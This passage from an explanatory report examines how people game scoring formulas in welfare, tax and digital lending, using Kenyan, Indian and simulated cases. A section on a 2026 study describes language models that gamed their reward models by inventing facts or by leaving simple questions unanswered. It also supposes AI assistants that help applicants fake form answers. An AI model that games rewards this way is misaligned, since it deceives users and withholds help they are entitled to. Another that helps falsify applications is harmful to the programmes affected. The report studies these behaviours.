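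Some people also found it much easier than others to change their behaviour, with a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy as one at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier, but most of the variation had no visible explanation. If everyone found it equally easy, as in the example, there would be no reason to change the weights to make a rule robust.

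### Secret and published rules

In the last weeks of the experiment, which ended in January 2020, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about ten dollars) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income or above-average intelligence. The researchers knew people's actual traits from a survey and a short test or, for some traits, from the person's first week of phone use. They randomly assigned people to a standard or robust rule, and to a secret or published version of it. People with the published version saw the formula in plain words and could use a calculator with sliders to try out different amounts of calling and texting.

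The standard rule came from LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that drops the less useful behaviours. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours. For income, the standard rule started from 301 shillings, added 0.63 for each call made, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The robust rule gave calls nearly the same weight, 0.54, but subtracted only 0.11 for each text sent. It left out the total number of texts received and subtracted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

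When people saw only the target, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the rules went in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they could read the formula. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to rely on individually, but the difference suggests that people wanted to game the secret rules and didn't know how.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each person earned with what he or she should have earned given his or her true trait. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives an error in dollars. The table also includes predictions for income from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. These are the behaviour model's predictions for rules that the researchers re-estimated with corrected costs after the experiment.

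| Error in dollars | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All targets, published | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Income, secret | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income, published | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Income, secret (predicted) | 3.57 | 3.58 |
| Income, published (predicted) | 3.88 | 3.59 |

When the formulas were published, the robust rules were 11 percent more accurate across all targets, a difference that chance would produce only about 2 percent of the time. Average payouts were also lower under the robust rules, at $3.54 per person compared with $3.96. When the formulas were kept secret, the two kinds of rule performed almost equally well. The field results for income alone also favored the robust rules, but this could easily be due to chance because each published rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

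Björkegren and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much accuracy is lost when the rules are made public. Publishing the standard rules raised their error by 23 percent. Publishing robust rules instead led to an error 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rules, or 11 percent higher than that of the secret robust ones. The 2020 version of the paper gave 23 and about 8 percent, and the 2023 version gave 17 and 6, so the estimates have changed, but the increase was smaller for robust rules in each version.

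The harm from disclosing the rules is less certain than the advantage of the robust rules. Some participants had earlier received rewards for the same behaviours that a rule scored, and might have learned from them. When the researchers left these people out, the robust rules still had a smaller error than the standard rules when both were disclosed, 4.11 dollars against 4.68. But the standard rules now had a larger error when kept secret, 5.12 dollars, than when disclosed. The secret figure is noisy, with a standard error of 0.45, so it does not show that disclosure helped. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that disclosure did any harm among the remaining participants.

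The model also greatly overestimated the damage from gaming under the published standard rules, predicting an average error of 7.78 dollars when the actual error was 4.64. For the robust rules it predicted 4.02, close to the actual 4.13. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and may not need exact estimates of the cost of changing behaviour. If so, governments that could never afford such an experiment might still be able to use the idea.

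### Cheaper ways to get a robust rule

An official could simply exclude behaviours that are easy to fake. The 2026 appendix simulates this by fitting a standard rule to the half of the behaviours that are hardest to change. When the rule is disclosed, its predicted error for income is 3.60 dollars, against 3.59 for the robust rule and 3.88 for the standard rule using all the behaviours. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from knowing which behaviours to avoid. For intelligence, excluding the behaviours that are easy to change didn't help, and the robust rule helped very little.

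That approach requires knowing how easily people can change each behaviour. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty measured in the experiment. Even so, a rule based on these guesses had a predicted error of 3.64 dollars for income, about four-fifths of the way from the standard rule's error to the robust rule's. For intelligence, the guesses made no real difference.

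These comparisons all come from the researchers' model of behaviour, which predicted that the standard rules would perform worse than they did, so the true savings are probably smaller. The comparisons still suggest that a ministry with a small budget could sensibly start by asking people who know the applicants which answers are easy to fake. It could then drop those items or give them less weight, and pay for an experiment only if the remaining formula predicts too poorly.

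### From rewards to real loans

The Nairobi experiment is a good test of whether a score stays accurate when people game it, but its rules predicted poorly even without gaming. Phone habits explained less than 3 percent of the variation in participants' incomes, which Björkegren and colleagues attribute to a small, fairly uniform group and a short period of observation. By a rough calculation from that figure, paying everyone the same sum would have produced an error of about 3.62 dollars for income. Under disclosure, the robust rule's predicted error of 3.59 dollars is barely lower than that, and the standard rule's 3.88 is higher.

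The choice of target traits probably exaggerated the robust method's advantage. The researchers deliberately picked traits for which the two approaches produced clearly different rules, and they say these may not be representative. For a trait that depends on behaviours nobody can fake, the two rules would be nearly identical.

The participants and the stakes also limit the results. Participants owned smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They may be similar enough to borrowers for the results to apply to lending, since CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution* describes digital borrowers in Kenya and Tanzania as mostly young, urban men. But they are a poor match for the rural families a government might want to reach when it uses phone data to award cash transfers. Those families may have a simpler phone or share one.

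Payments averaged three to four dollars, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time (about 4.80 dollars), but a place in a welfare programme can be worth far more. In the model, doubling the payment per text doubles the number of fake texts. Each offer lasted only a week. A lender that looks at six months of records is harder to fool because borrowers have to keep up the changed behaviour for longer, but they also have six months to share what they learn with each other.

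The experiment's most important limitation is that it paid rewards instead of making loans. Participants kept what they earned, but an honest borrower has to repay a loan, so a higher limit is worth less to her than the same amount in cash. It is worth the full amount to a borrower who plans to disappear. The people least likely to repay therefore probably have the strongest motive to fake the behaviour that raises their scores, and the experiment couldn't reproduce this.

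Simulations in the 2026 appendix show how much a relationship between gaming ability and the outcome can matter. When the people the designer wanted to reward found faking easier, gaming reduced an ordinary regression's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, because the right people were the ones faking. When they found it harder, the error rose to 80.1. The robust rule cut that to 29.5, but only because it was built using the relationship between gaming ability and the outcome. A lender could learn that relationship by randomly assigning borrowers to different published rules and recording who repaid, but it would lose some money on borrowers who had learned to fake.

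## Retraining and stronger optimization on the same proxy

The Nairobi researchers finalized their rules before publishing them. Lenders more often keep their rules secret and refit them when predictions go wrong, as Björkegren and colleagues describe. A government could also replace its regression with software that searches much harder for high scores. Both changes optimize the same proxy more strongly, and whether they help depends on the kind of errors it contains and how people react.

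### Selecting on a noisy score

Let V be a household's true need, measured from the average, and let its score be

P = V + e

where e is an error independent of V and with the same variance. Suppose both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among households with a score of 2, average need and average error must add up to 2. Since V and e have the same distribution and count equally in the score, each averages 1. Half of the apparent need is error. For bell curves with other variances,

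E[V | P] = P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

Stricter selection still picks needier households on average. Households with a score of 4 have an average need of 2, compared with 1 for those with a score of 2, so the difference in need is half the difference in scores.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest version of Goodhart's law to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here is to halve every score. A least squares regression already does this, since it predicts the average for each set of traits, but a score with hand-set weights, like Senegal's for audits, does not. The correction makes the scores more accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so the same families get the aid.

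The same problem arises when analysts choose among many formulas. If software tries 1,000 of them and keeps the one with the best test result, luck probably raised that formula's result more than most, and the formula will do worse on new households. A fresh sample would show how much worse, but a government with little data may not have one.

### Rare but very large errors

The equal split between need and error depends on the bell curves. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge ones are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For a simple example with the same effect, suppose 100,000 families have needs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and their scores are exact except in 100 random files, where a clerk's misplaced decimal point produced an enormous score.

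| Families selected | Their average need |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 |
| 3,000 | 9.7 |
| 200 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Stricter selection helps until about 3,000 places are left. With only 100 places, every place goes to someone selected because of a clerical error, and a lottery would work just as well.

This risk is small for a cash programme that covers a fifth of the population, but larger for a tax office that audits a few firms in every hundred. Senegal's audit score added at most ten points a year for a discrepancy, which limited how much one mistyped figure could raise a firm's score.

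El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it worse. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14 percent. These figures are rough because the underlying result assumes very small errors, and errors are fairly large at a correlation of 0.9. The figures also don't apply to bell-curve errors, where average need keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

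The proof assumes that errors are unrelated to need. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and construct a case where the errors are largest when the goal is lowest. The strictest selection on the proxy then gives the lowest value of the goal. Something similar could happen with recorded income. A trader with a large cash business may have no income on file and so look poorer than a badly paid cleaner.

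### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors | Half the apparent need at a score of 2 is error |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those behind the formula | A household of twenty gets an absurdly low predicted income |
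| Causal | The authority's own action breaks the link | A housing programme gives poor families tiled roofs |
| Adversarial | Other people act on the score for their own ends | Indonesian families deny owning televisions |

The invented formula used earlier to explain proxy means tests, which subtracts points for each extra person, illustrates the extremal variant. It predicts about 3,130 shillings a month per person for a family of four with an iron-sheet roof and no radio, but only 284 for a household of twenty. A survey would contain few households that large, so a good overall fit is little evidence that the formula is accurate for them. Yet a programme that starts with the lowest scores would pay them first.

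The adversarial variant includes cobra effects, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for cases where the authority's own incentive causes the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Brazil's minimum payment per family is similar because it rewarded relatives for registering separately.

A stronger optimizer worsens the regressional and extremal variants even if nobody cheats, because it finds higher scores and more unusual cases. Better measurement reduces both, but it helps less with the adversarial variant because people can fake the better measure too.

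### What a stronger optimizer learned

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied optimization against a fixed proxy by using reinforcement learning to train small language models to write answers that a scoring model would rate highly. Two larger scoring models stood in for true quality. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off but did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point.

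Two of the scoring models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8 percent, but neither checked facts, and models trained against them learned to exploit different flaws. One scoring model rewarded confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent laws, studies and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

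A ministry that compares two formulas on past data has the same blind spot, because equally accurate formulas may reward different kinds of gaming. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more answers than expected just below a threshold that triggered audits, much like the surplus of Colombian families just below 47 points. They call this only a first sign, and the models were far simpler than a population of taxpayers.

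### When a model changes its own data

If a government regularly refits its formula to keep up with gaming, the new data come from people who have already reacted to the old formula. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

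Suppose a tax office predicts what percentage of firms in a sector will evade tax, and audits more when it expects more evasion. Firms respond to the audits, so that

evasion = 60 − k × prediction

where k measures how strongly they respond. Each year the office uses the evasion it has just observed as its next prediction. (Real offices rarely see the true rate, because they have selective labels.) The last column shows an office that averages the two latest years once it has them.

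| Year | Prediction, k = 0.5 | Prediction, k = 1.2 | Prediction, k = 1.2, two years' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 32.9 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 20.5 | 27.0 |

With k at 0.5, the predictions settle at 40. With k at 1.2, a prediction of 27.3 would be accurate, but the office overshoots it by more each year. A low prediction leads to few audits, so evasion rises and the next prediction is high, which leads to many audits. Each refit multiplies the distance from the accurate prediction by k, so the predictions settle only if k is below 1.

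Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition. Retraining is certain to settle if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The constant γ measures how steeply the model's error grows away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change. For the tax office, which minimizes squared error, γ/β equals 1 and ε equals k. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails, though retraining may still settle on a stable model.

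Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining settles in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the example, averaging two years of data is enough to stop the swings.

A stable prediction isn't necessarily a good policy. With k at 0.5, the office ends up predicting 40 percent evasion and finding 40 percent. If it kept auditing as though it expected 60 percent, only 30 percent of firms would evade. The prediction would then be twice the actual rate, and an analyst who cared only about accuracy would lower it, which would raise evasion.

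Most of the evidence on such loops comes from theory and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues used real records of 18,357 borrowers but simulated how borrowers changed three of their ten recorded traits. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining could also settle slowly or on a bad rule. Rosenfeld and Xu write in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2026) that research on strategic behaviour and performative prediction "remains mostly theoretical".

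Welfare formulas go through this loop slowly. Colombia kept each version of its poverty score for years, which gave people time to learn how it worked. A digital lender can refit its model far more often, so unstable retraining is a more immediate risk in digital lending.

### Tax schedules learned in simulation

A government could try to anticipate people's reactions before it changes a rule. The AI Economist, a project led by the company Salesforce, did this for income tax in a simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, while a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The workers used reinforcement learning to raise their own welfare, and the planner used it to raise everyone's.

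*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reported that the learned tax schedule improved the product of equality and productivity by 16 percent over the best alternative. The alternative was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. A later version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reported gains of 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten.

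The simulated workers also gamed the tax. High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, because the planner taxed some middle incomes more heavily than higher ones. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 150 coins a year and 10 percent above that. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total, while one who earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 75. Workers did not do this under a schedule modelled on US federal tax, where rates rise with income. The learned schedule still produced higher welfare than the alternatives, because the planner had trained against workers who behaved this way.

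The 2020 version also tested a learned tax schedule on paid online participants. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity, so the 16 percent advantage did not carry over. It did better on a welfare measure that gives poorer people more weight. Zheng and colleagues called this a preliminary suggestion that the method could work in real settings. In 2021 they wrote that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

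More recent simulations use language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play both the planner and 100 workers, with backgrounds and skills based on US census data. The planner's tax schedule raised welfare 93 percent above its level under current US federal rates. A schedule found by adjusting rates on a grid, which the researchers label a Saez schedule, raised it 114 percent. The researchers claim in the abstract to improve on Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule raised welfare more in both of the paper's main comparisons. It had an advantage because the researchers started from the planner's solution to build it.

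The planner also did worse when it revised taxes too soon. It reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 8 steps, compared with 90 percent with tax years of 128 steps. Workers took about 120 steps to adjust, so on shorter cycles the planner was learning from people who were still changing their behaviour. A ministry that refits a formula a few months after launch could also be using data from people who are still adjusting.

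In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner produced the best outcome of the four tax systems compared, including Saez's. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends this kind of simulation from one government to several.

We can't learn much from these results about governments with little data, because workers in the simulations by Zheng, Karten and their colleagues can choose how much to earn but can't hide their earnings. Senegal's tax office would gain little from perfect tax rates if it couldn't see the income they apply to.

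### AI in the hands of applicants

The simulated workers found their tax savings by trial and error, and real applicants could use software to do the searching. What follows is inference, because the field studies of gaming in Indonesia, Mexico and Nairobi did not measure the use of AI tools.

The most direct effect would be to make manipulation easier. A chatbot could tell a family which answers on an online form are likely to lower its bill, and an app could space out transfers between relatives so that an account looks like a shop's. In the earlier lending example, where half the customers fake their texting, halving the cost of a fake text would double the faking. The error this adds to an ordinary score would quadruple, from 16.4 to 65.6, and a robust rule's best weight on texts would fall from 6 to about 4.4.

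A tool for faking behaviour can do less harm if everybody uses it than if only some people do, because a lender can correct for faking that is the same for everyone. In Nairobi, people with advanced technical skills already found it somewhat easier to change their behaviour, so new tools might widen the gap at first and narrow it once they are common. Families without a smartphone would lose out either way.

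Keeping a formula secret would probably protect it less, because software could rebuild one like Kenya's from survey data, as the journalists did, and show each family how much a radio or a covered toilet adds to its premium. The software would be less useful where an enumerator visits the home, and almost useless against a property tax based on location and built area.

Many people would use such tools honestly. A tax assistant can remind a shopkeeper to claim a deduction, and an application assistant can help someone who struggles with official forms. Even honest use may shift scores if the software corrects only the mistakes that hurt its user. Scores shifted in a similar way when Georgian families asked for second interviews.

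AI assistants would also make it harder to tell who is gaming the system, because the assistant may find the loophole and the applicant may sign the form without knowing that an answer is false.

### Who changes the rules in deployed systems

The simulated planners revise tax rules without human approval. In Kenya, Colombia and Senegal, people decided what each formula should predict or reward and when to replace it, even where software estimated its weights.

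Pakistan has gone further in automating the selection of cases. The Federal Board of Revenue's *FBR's Transformation Plan* describes the customs risk engine as the country's "first fully automated, artificial-intelligence powered risk management system". The engine, rather than officers, now picks consignments for inspection, using world prices, past declarations and unusual behaviour. The board also lists an AI tool for selecting tax audits. It reports that inspections have fallen while detected fraud has risen, but does not say whether the engine is retrained automatically or who approves changes to its rules.

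Choosing which containers to open is a much narrower power than setting a tariff or deciding who is poor. It can still create the loop that Perdomo and colleagues describe if the engine is trained on the results of the inspections it selects. If the engine were also retrained automatically, a corrupt inspector's false reports could change its risk ratings without any official approving the change.

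## Agencies that measure their own success

The agency that runs a scoring system usually also reports how well it works. In Pakistan's customs dispute, both sides relied on figures from inside the same tax authority. Unlike the governments that overstated their vaccination rates, an agency in this position can improve its reported results without falsifying anything or changing what happens to anyone. It may report a running total that can never fall, or lower its failure rate by dividing its failures by a larger number.

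Accounts also record wrongful payments better than wrongful refusals. If a welfare office pays an ineligible family, an auditor can later pick out the payment and visit the family, but refusing an eligible family leaves no payment to check. Brazil's auditors drew their sample from recipients, so they could not have found families who were wrongly refused. If an office reports lower spending as an achievement, wrongful refusals add to its apparent success.

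### How Samagra Vedika joins records

Telangana, a state in southern India, began using software called Samagra Vedika in its food programme in 2016. The software combines records about a person from as many as 30 government databases. It looks for records showing that a family breaks an eligibility rule, whereas a proxy means test predicts income from possessions. To get a card for subsidized grain, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. The family may not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job.

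The software has to determine whether a record on the ration list and one on the vehicle register describe the same man, often without a shared identity number. Amnesty International describes the technique, called entity resolution. The program first cleans the records and groups similar ones, because comparing all of the state's 380 million records with each other would take too long. It then compares pairs of records by name and address and, where possible, by date of birth, phone number and father's name. It scores each pair by how likely the two records are to describe the same person, and merges pairs that score above a threshold into one profile.

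Machine learning helps set these scores, so the optimizer again only makes predictions. A strict threshold would miss the match if a clerk wrote "Murali" in one file and "Muralee" in another, while a loose one joins strangers with similar names.

### A rickshaw puller with a car

The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016. In 2021 officials rejected her application for a new one because her husband supposedly owned a car. The software had matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller with mouth cancer who has since died, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

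Bee traced the car's registration number and its real owner with help from a local charity. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, but then told her that her family earned too much, which the reporters say was untrue. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but not to agree with it.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of this, since it was only a pilot in 2016 and reached most welfare schemes by 2018. Deccan Herald reported that 2.1 million cards in a later court case were cancelled on the basis of a computer algorithm. But the petitioner's lawyer also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers, which are India's biometric IDs, and the state's lawyer said the cancellations were part of a national exercise.

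None of these accounts breaks down the cancellations by cause. The Pulitzer Center investigation attributes several thousand wrongful exclusions to faulty data and bad decisions by the software. The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families named in the court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly matched all three.

### What the field checks found

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to verify in the field all of the about 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 directive from the national government. The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed.

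The true share of cancellations that were wrong could be lower than the 7.5 percent the reporters give as a minimum, because about three-quarters of the families had not applied and those who did probably had a better claim than the rest. It could also be higher, because some eligible families may have given up or never heard of the order, and officials may have refused others twice on bad grounds, as they did Bee.

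The checks show that at least 15,471 families qualified in 2022, although some may have become poor enough only after losing their cards. That is less than 1 percent of the cancelled cards. If the remaining applicants qualified at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000 families. The state had said that its software linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors.

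### When every deletion counts as a saving

The government at first described everyone it had removed as a fraudulent claimant and said that the removals had saved large sums. Posidex, which built the software, advertises savings of "a few hundred crores" (several billion rupees) a year. Neither has published data that would let anyone check these claims.

If s is the yearly cost of a card, an agency that treats every deletion as a saving reports

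reported saving = s × (correct deletions + wrongful deletions)

A wrongful deletion adds as much to this figure as a correct one. Suppose a state has 100,000 cards that each cost it 5,000 rupees a year, and 5,000 of them belong to families with cars. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the state loosens its matching threshold. The last column is the saving on car owners minus the value of the food the state withholds from other families.

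| Match threshold | Car owners removed | Other families removed | Reported saving, million rupees | Saving on car owners minus food wrongly withheld, million rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 100 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 600 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.7 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

By the agency's measure, 0.7 is the best threshold. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the reported saving by 14.5 million rupees, but 12 million of that is food withheld from families who have no car. The middle threshold is best if a rupee of food wrongly withheld counts as much as a rupee saved, and a stricter one may be best if wrongly withheld food counts for more. Deleting a card can also save nothing, for instance if the cardholder has died and nobody was collecting the grain.

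David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, argues that the state has to find enough fraud to justify what the system costs, and so has an incentive to accept more false matches. In a presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department put financial savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This is evidence of an incentive, but the state has not disclosed its matching threshold, so it doesn't show that anyone loosened the threshold to increase savings. Amnesty tried to test the company's general matching product with invented records, but access was too expensive.

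Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the IT department, defended the system by arguing that the old home checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious argument, given what local officials did with Colombia's poverty scores. He also said departments had tested the software on samples and found it very accurate.

His other figures are less convincing. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports his claim that the software now filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. A program that rejected every application would reach 100 percent, so this figure doesn't show whether the software wrongly excludes genuine applicants. He also said journalists had found one genuine applicant whom the system excluded, but they had confirmed three.

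By January 2024, the state had received about two million new applications for ration cards and was using the same software to screen them. Other Indian states have built similar systems. The Reporters' Collective found that thousands of people in Haryana lost their pensions after a state database wrongly listed them as dead.

### Two figures for the same loans

Kenya's Hustler Fund also reports on its own performance, and the issue is which denominator to use. The state set up the fund in November 2022 to make 14-day loans of 500 to 50,000 shillings by phone, at 8 percent annual interest. New borrowers usually start at 500, and the fund raises their limit as they repay. The fund has not published its formula for grading borrowers, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a fitted model or a set of fixed rules.

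In July 2024 the responsible minister, Simon Chelugui, gave a repayment rate of 78 percent. Borrowers had repaid 42.5 billion of the 54.5 billion shillings the Hustler Fund had lent (Murimi, 2024, *Hustler Fund reports 78% repayment rate amid management scrutiny*). Auditors of the same loans found that 64 percent of the money owed to the fund at the end of June 2024, or 8.7 billion of about 13.6 billion shillings, had been outstanding for more than a year, according to Kenyans.co.ke.

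The two figures are compatible. According to the fund's later accounts, it had lent 54.4 billion shillings by June 2024 and received 42.3 billion in repayments, which leaves 12.1 billion in unpaid principal. Most of the difference between that and 13.6 billion is interest.

A small example shows why the percentages differ so much. Suppose a fund lends 500 shillings to each of 20 people. Ten of them repay after two weeks, borrow again and keep doing so, while the other ten never repay. Once the reliable ten have each repaid n loans, the repayment rate is

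5,000n / (5,000n + 5,000) = n / (n + 1)

If half of a lender's borrowers default on their first loan and the other half repay and keep borrowing, the share of loans repaid rises from 50 percent after the first loan to 80 percent after the fourth. The rate rises because the reliable borrowers keep adding repaid loans to the total, even though the defaulters have still repaid nothing.

The auditors' percentage has the opposite weakness. Repaid loans drop out of the balance, so old debts soon make up most of what is left. In the example, all the remaining debt would eventually be more than a year old, even if only one person in 20 had defaulted.

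The minister's figure therefore measures how much of all the money ever lent has been repaid. The auditors' figure measures how much of the present debt the fund is unlikely to recover. Neither measures the share of people who repay. In 2025 the ministry's principal secretary counted 9 million good borrowers among 25.8 million registered customers, according to Eastleigh Voice's *No evidence to support Sh6 billion Hustler Fund write-off*.

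### Totals that can only grow

The fund's history looks much like the example. The table combines figures from the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers*, the Office of the President of Kenya's *Hustler Fund Loan Limit Raised, President Ruto* and the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (2026). All amounts are in billions of shillings. Repayments for June 2023 are lending minus debt.

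| Date | Lent since launch | Repaid since launch | Share repaid | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 32.0 | 21.5 | 67% | 10.5 |
| November 2023 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 72% | 10.9 |
| June 2024 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 78% | 12.1 |
| June 2025 | 72.3 | 58.7 | 81% | 13.6 |

The repayment rate rose by 14 points in two years, while the unpaid debt grew by 3.1 billion shillings. Most of that debt dates from the first months. By June 2023, about 14.2 million loans were more than 90 days overdue, with an average of 579 shillings each. That is close to the size of a first loan, which suggests that many people borrowed once and did not repay.

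Running totals can also hide a decline. In the fund's annual report for the year to June 2025, which the Office of the Auditor-General published with its audit, the chairman wrote that lending had increased by 33.4 percent and repayments by 38.7 percent, which he attributed to higher uptake and better credit behaviour. But he was comparing totals since the launch. The report's cash-flow statement shows that lending during the year fell from 22.3 to 17.9 billion shillings and repayments from 20.5 to 16.4 billion. Repayments came to about 92 percent of new lending in both years, so there is no sign that borrowers' behaviour improved.

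That 92 percent is still much better than the fund's critics suggest. But it is only a rough guide to how recent loans perform, because some of the payments settle older debts and borrowers still had time to repay the newest loans. A better measure would be the share of all loans made in a given month that borrowers had repaid by 90 days after the due date.

Officials have also chosen a denominator that makes the share of bad loans look smaller. Mwanaspoti's *Over half of Hustler Fund borrowers default, bad loans hit Sh11bn* gives a non-performing loan ratio of 21 percent. Lenders normally calculate this ratio by dividing bad loans by loans outstanding. But 11 billion shillings is 21 percent of about 52 billion, which is close to everything the fund had lent by September 2024. Dividing the 11 billion by the 13.6 billion that borrowers owed in June 2024 gives about 80 percent.

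### The critics' estimate and the government's reply

The Kenya Human Rights Commission, an independent campaign group, called on the government to scrap the fund. It put the default rate at 68.3 percent and the cost to taxpayers at 71.5 percent. It calculated the cost by adding 8.2 percent for government borrowing and 3 percent for running costs to the default rate, then subtracting the 8 percent interest that borrowers pay.

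Neither figure is a good guide to the fund's losses. The default rate comes from December 2022, when the first 14-day loans were just falling due, and the same publication gives a rate of 32.4 percent for June 2023. The cost estimate also adds yearly interest rates to a one-time loss of principal, even though the loans last two weeks.

Wycliffe Oparanya, who had since become minister, called the publication "skewed, elitist, and politically motivated". According to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Defends Hustler Fund Against KHRC Report Alleging Failure*, his ministry objected that the report generalized from the first month, which is fair. The ministry also said that the state had put in 14 billion shillings, not 50 billion, and that the fund had reinvested this in a portfolio of more than 72 billion. A lender's portfolio normally means the loans that borrowers still owe, but the 72 billion counts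 each shilling about five times, once for every time the fund lent it out.

Taxpayers learn more from comparing what the state put in with what borrowers owe. By June 2025 the state had supplied 14.4 billion shillings for lending, and borrowers still owed nearly as much, 13.6 billion, in principal. Some of those loans were recent and borrowers will repay them, but much of the money was owed by people who had stopped paying.

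### How far anyone can check the figures

The Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, issued a disclaimer of opinion on the Hustler Fund's first accounts, meaning she could not get enough evidence to judge them. The fund had not supplied cashbooks or ledgers. The government blamed data extraction errors and a staff shortage, according to Abdikadir (2024), in *Auditor General raises red flag over Hustler Fund management*.

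She gave a qualified opinion for the year to June 2025, meaning she accepted the accounts apart from specified problems. One of her criticisms was that the fund has no loan system of its own and relies entirely on records kept by phone companies and other service providers. It therefore can't verify its repayment rate.

The auditors' latest figure must be too high. They reported that 13.2 billion shillings, or 87 percent of what borrowers owed in June 2025, was more than a year old. But 13.2 billion is exactly the restated total that borrowers owed in June 2024, so the figure could be right only if nobody had since repaid any of it, including loans made a few days before the 2024 accounts closed. The true share is probably still far higher than the fund's claim that less than 15 percent of its portfolio was at risk. The fund did not show how it calculated that number.

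Removing bad loans from the books would improve the figures without anyone repaying. The auditors found 386,735 accounts marked as closed although borrowers still owed 377 million shillings on them, under 3 percent of the unpaid principal. This may be a data error, which is how the managers explained similar closures a year earlier. If the fund had written off 6 billion shillings of its oldest debts in June 2024, the share of unpaid principal more than a year old would have dropped from 64 to 36 percent. Eastleigh Voice reported that the Auditor-General told members of parliament she had seen no evidence to support a write-off of that size.

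### Whether the grades predict repayment

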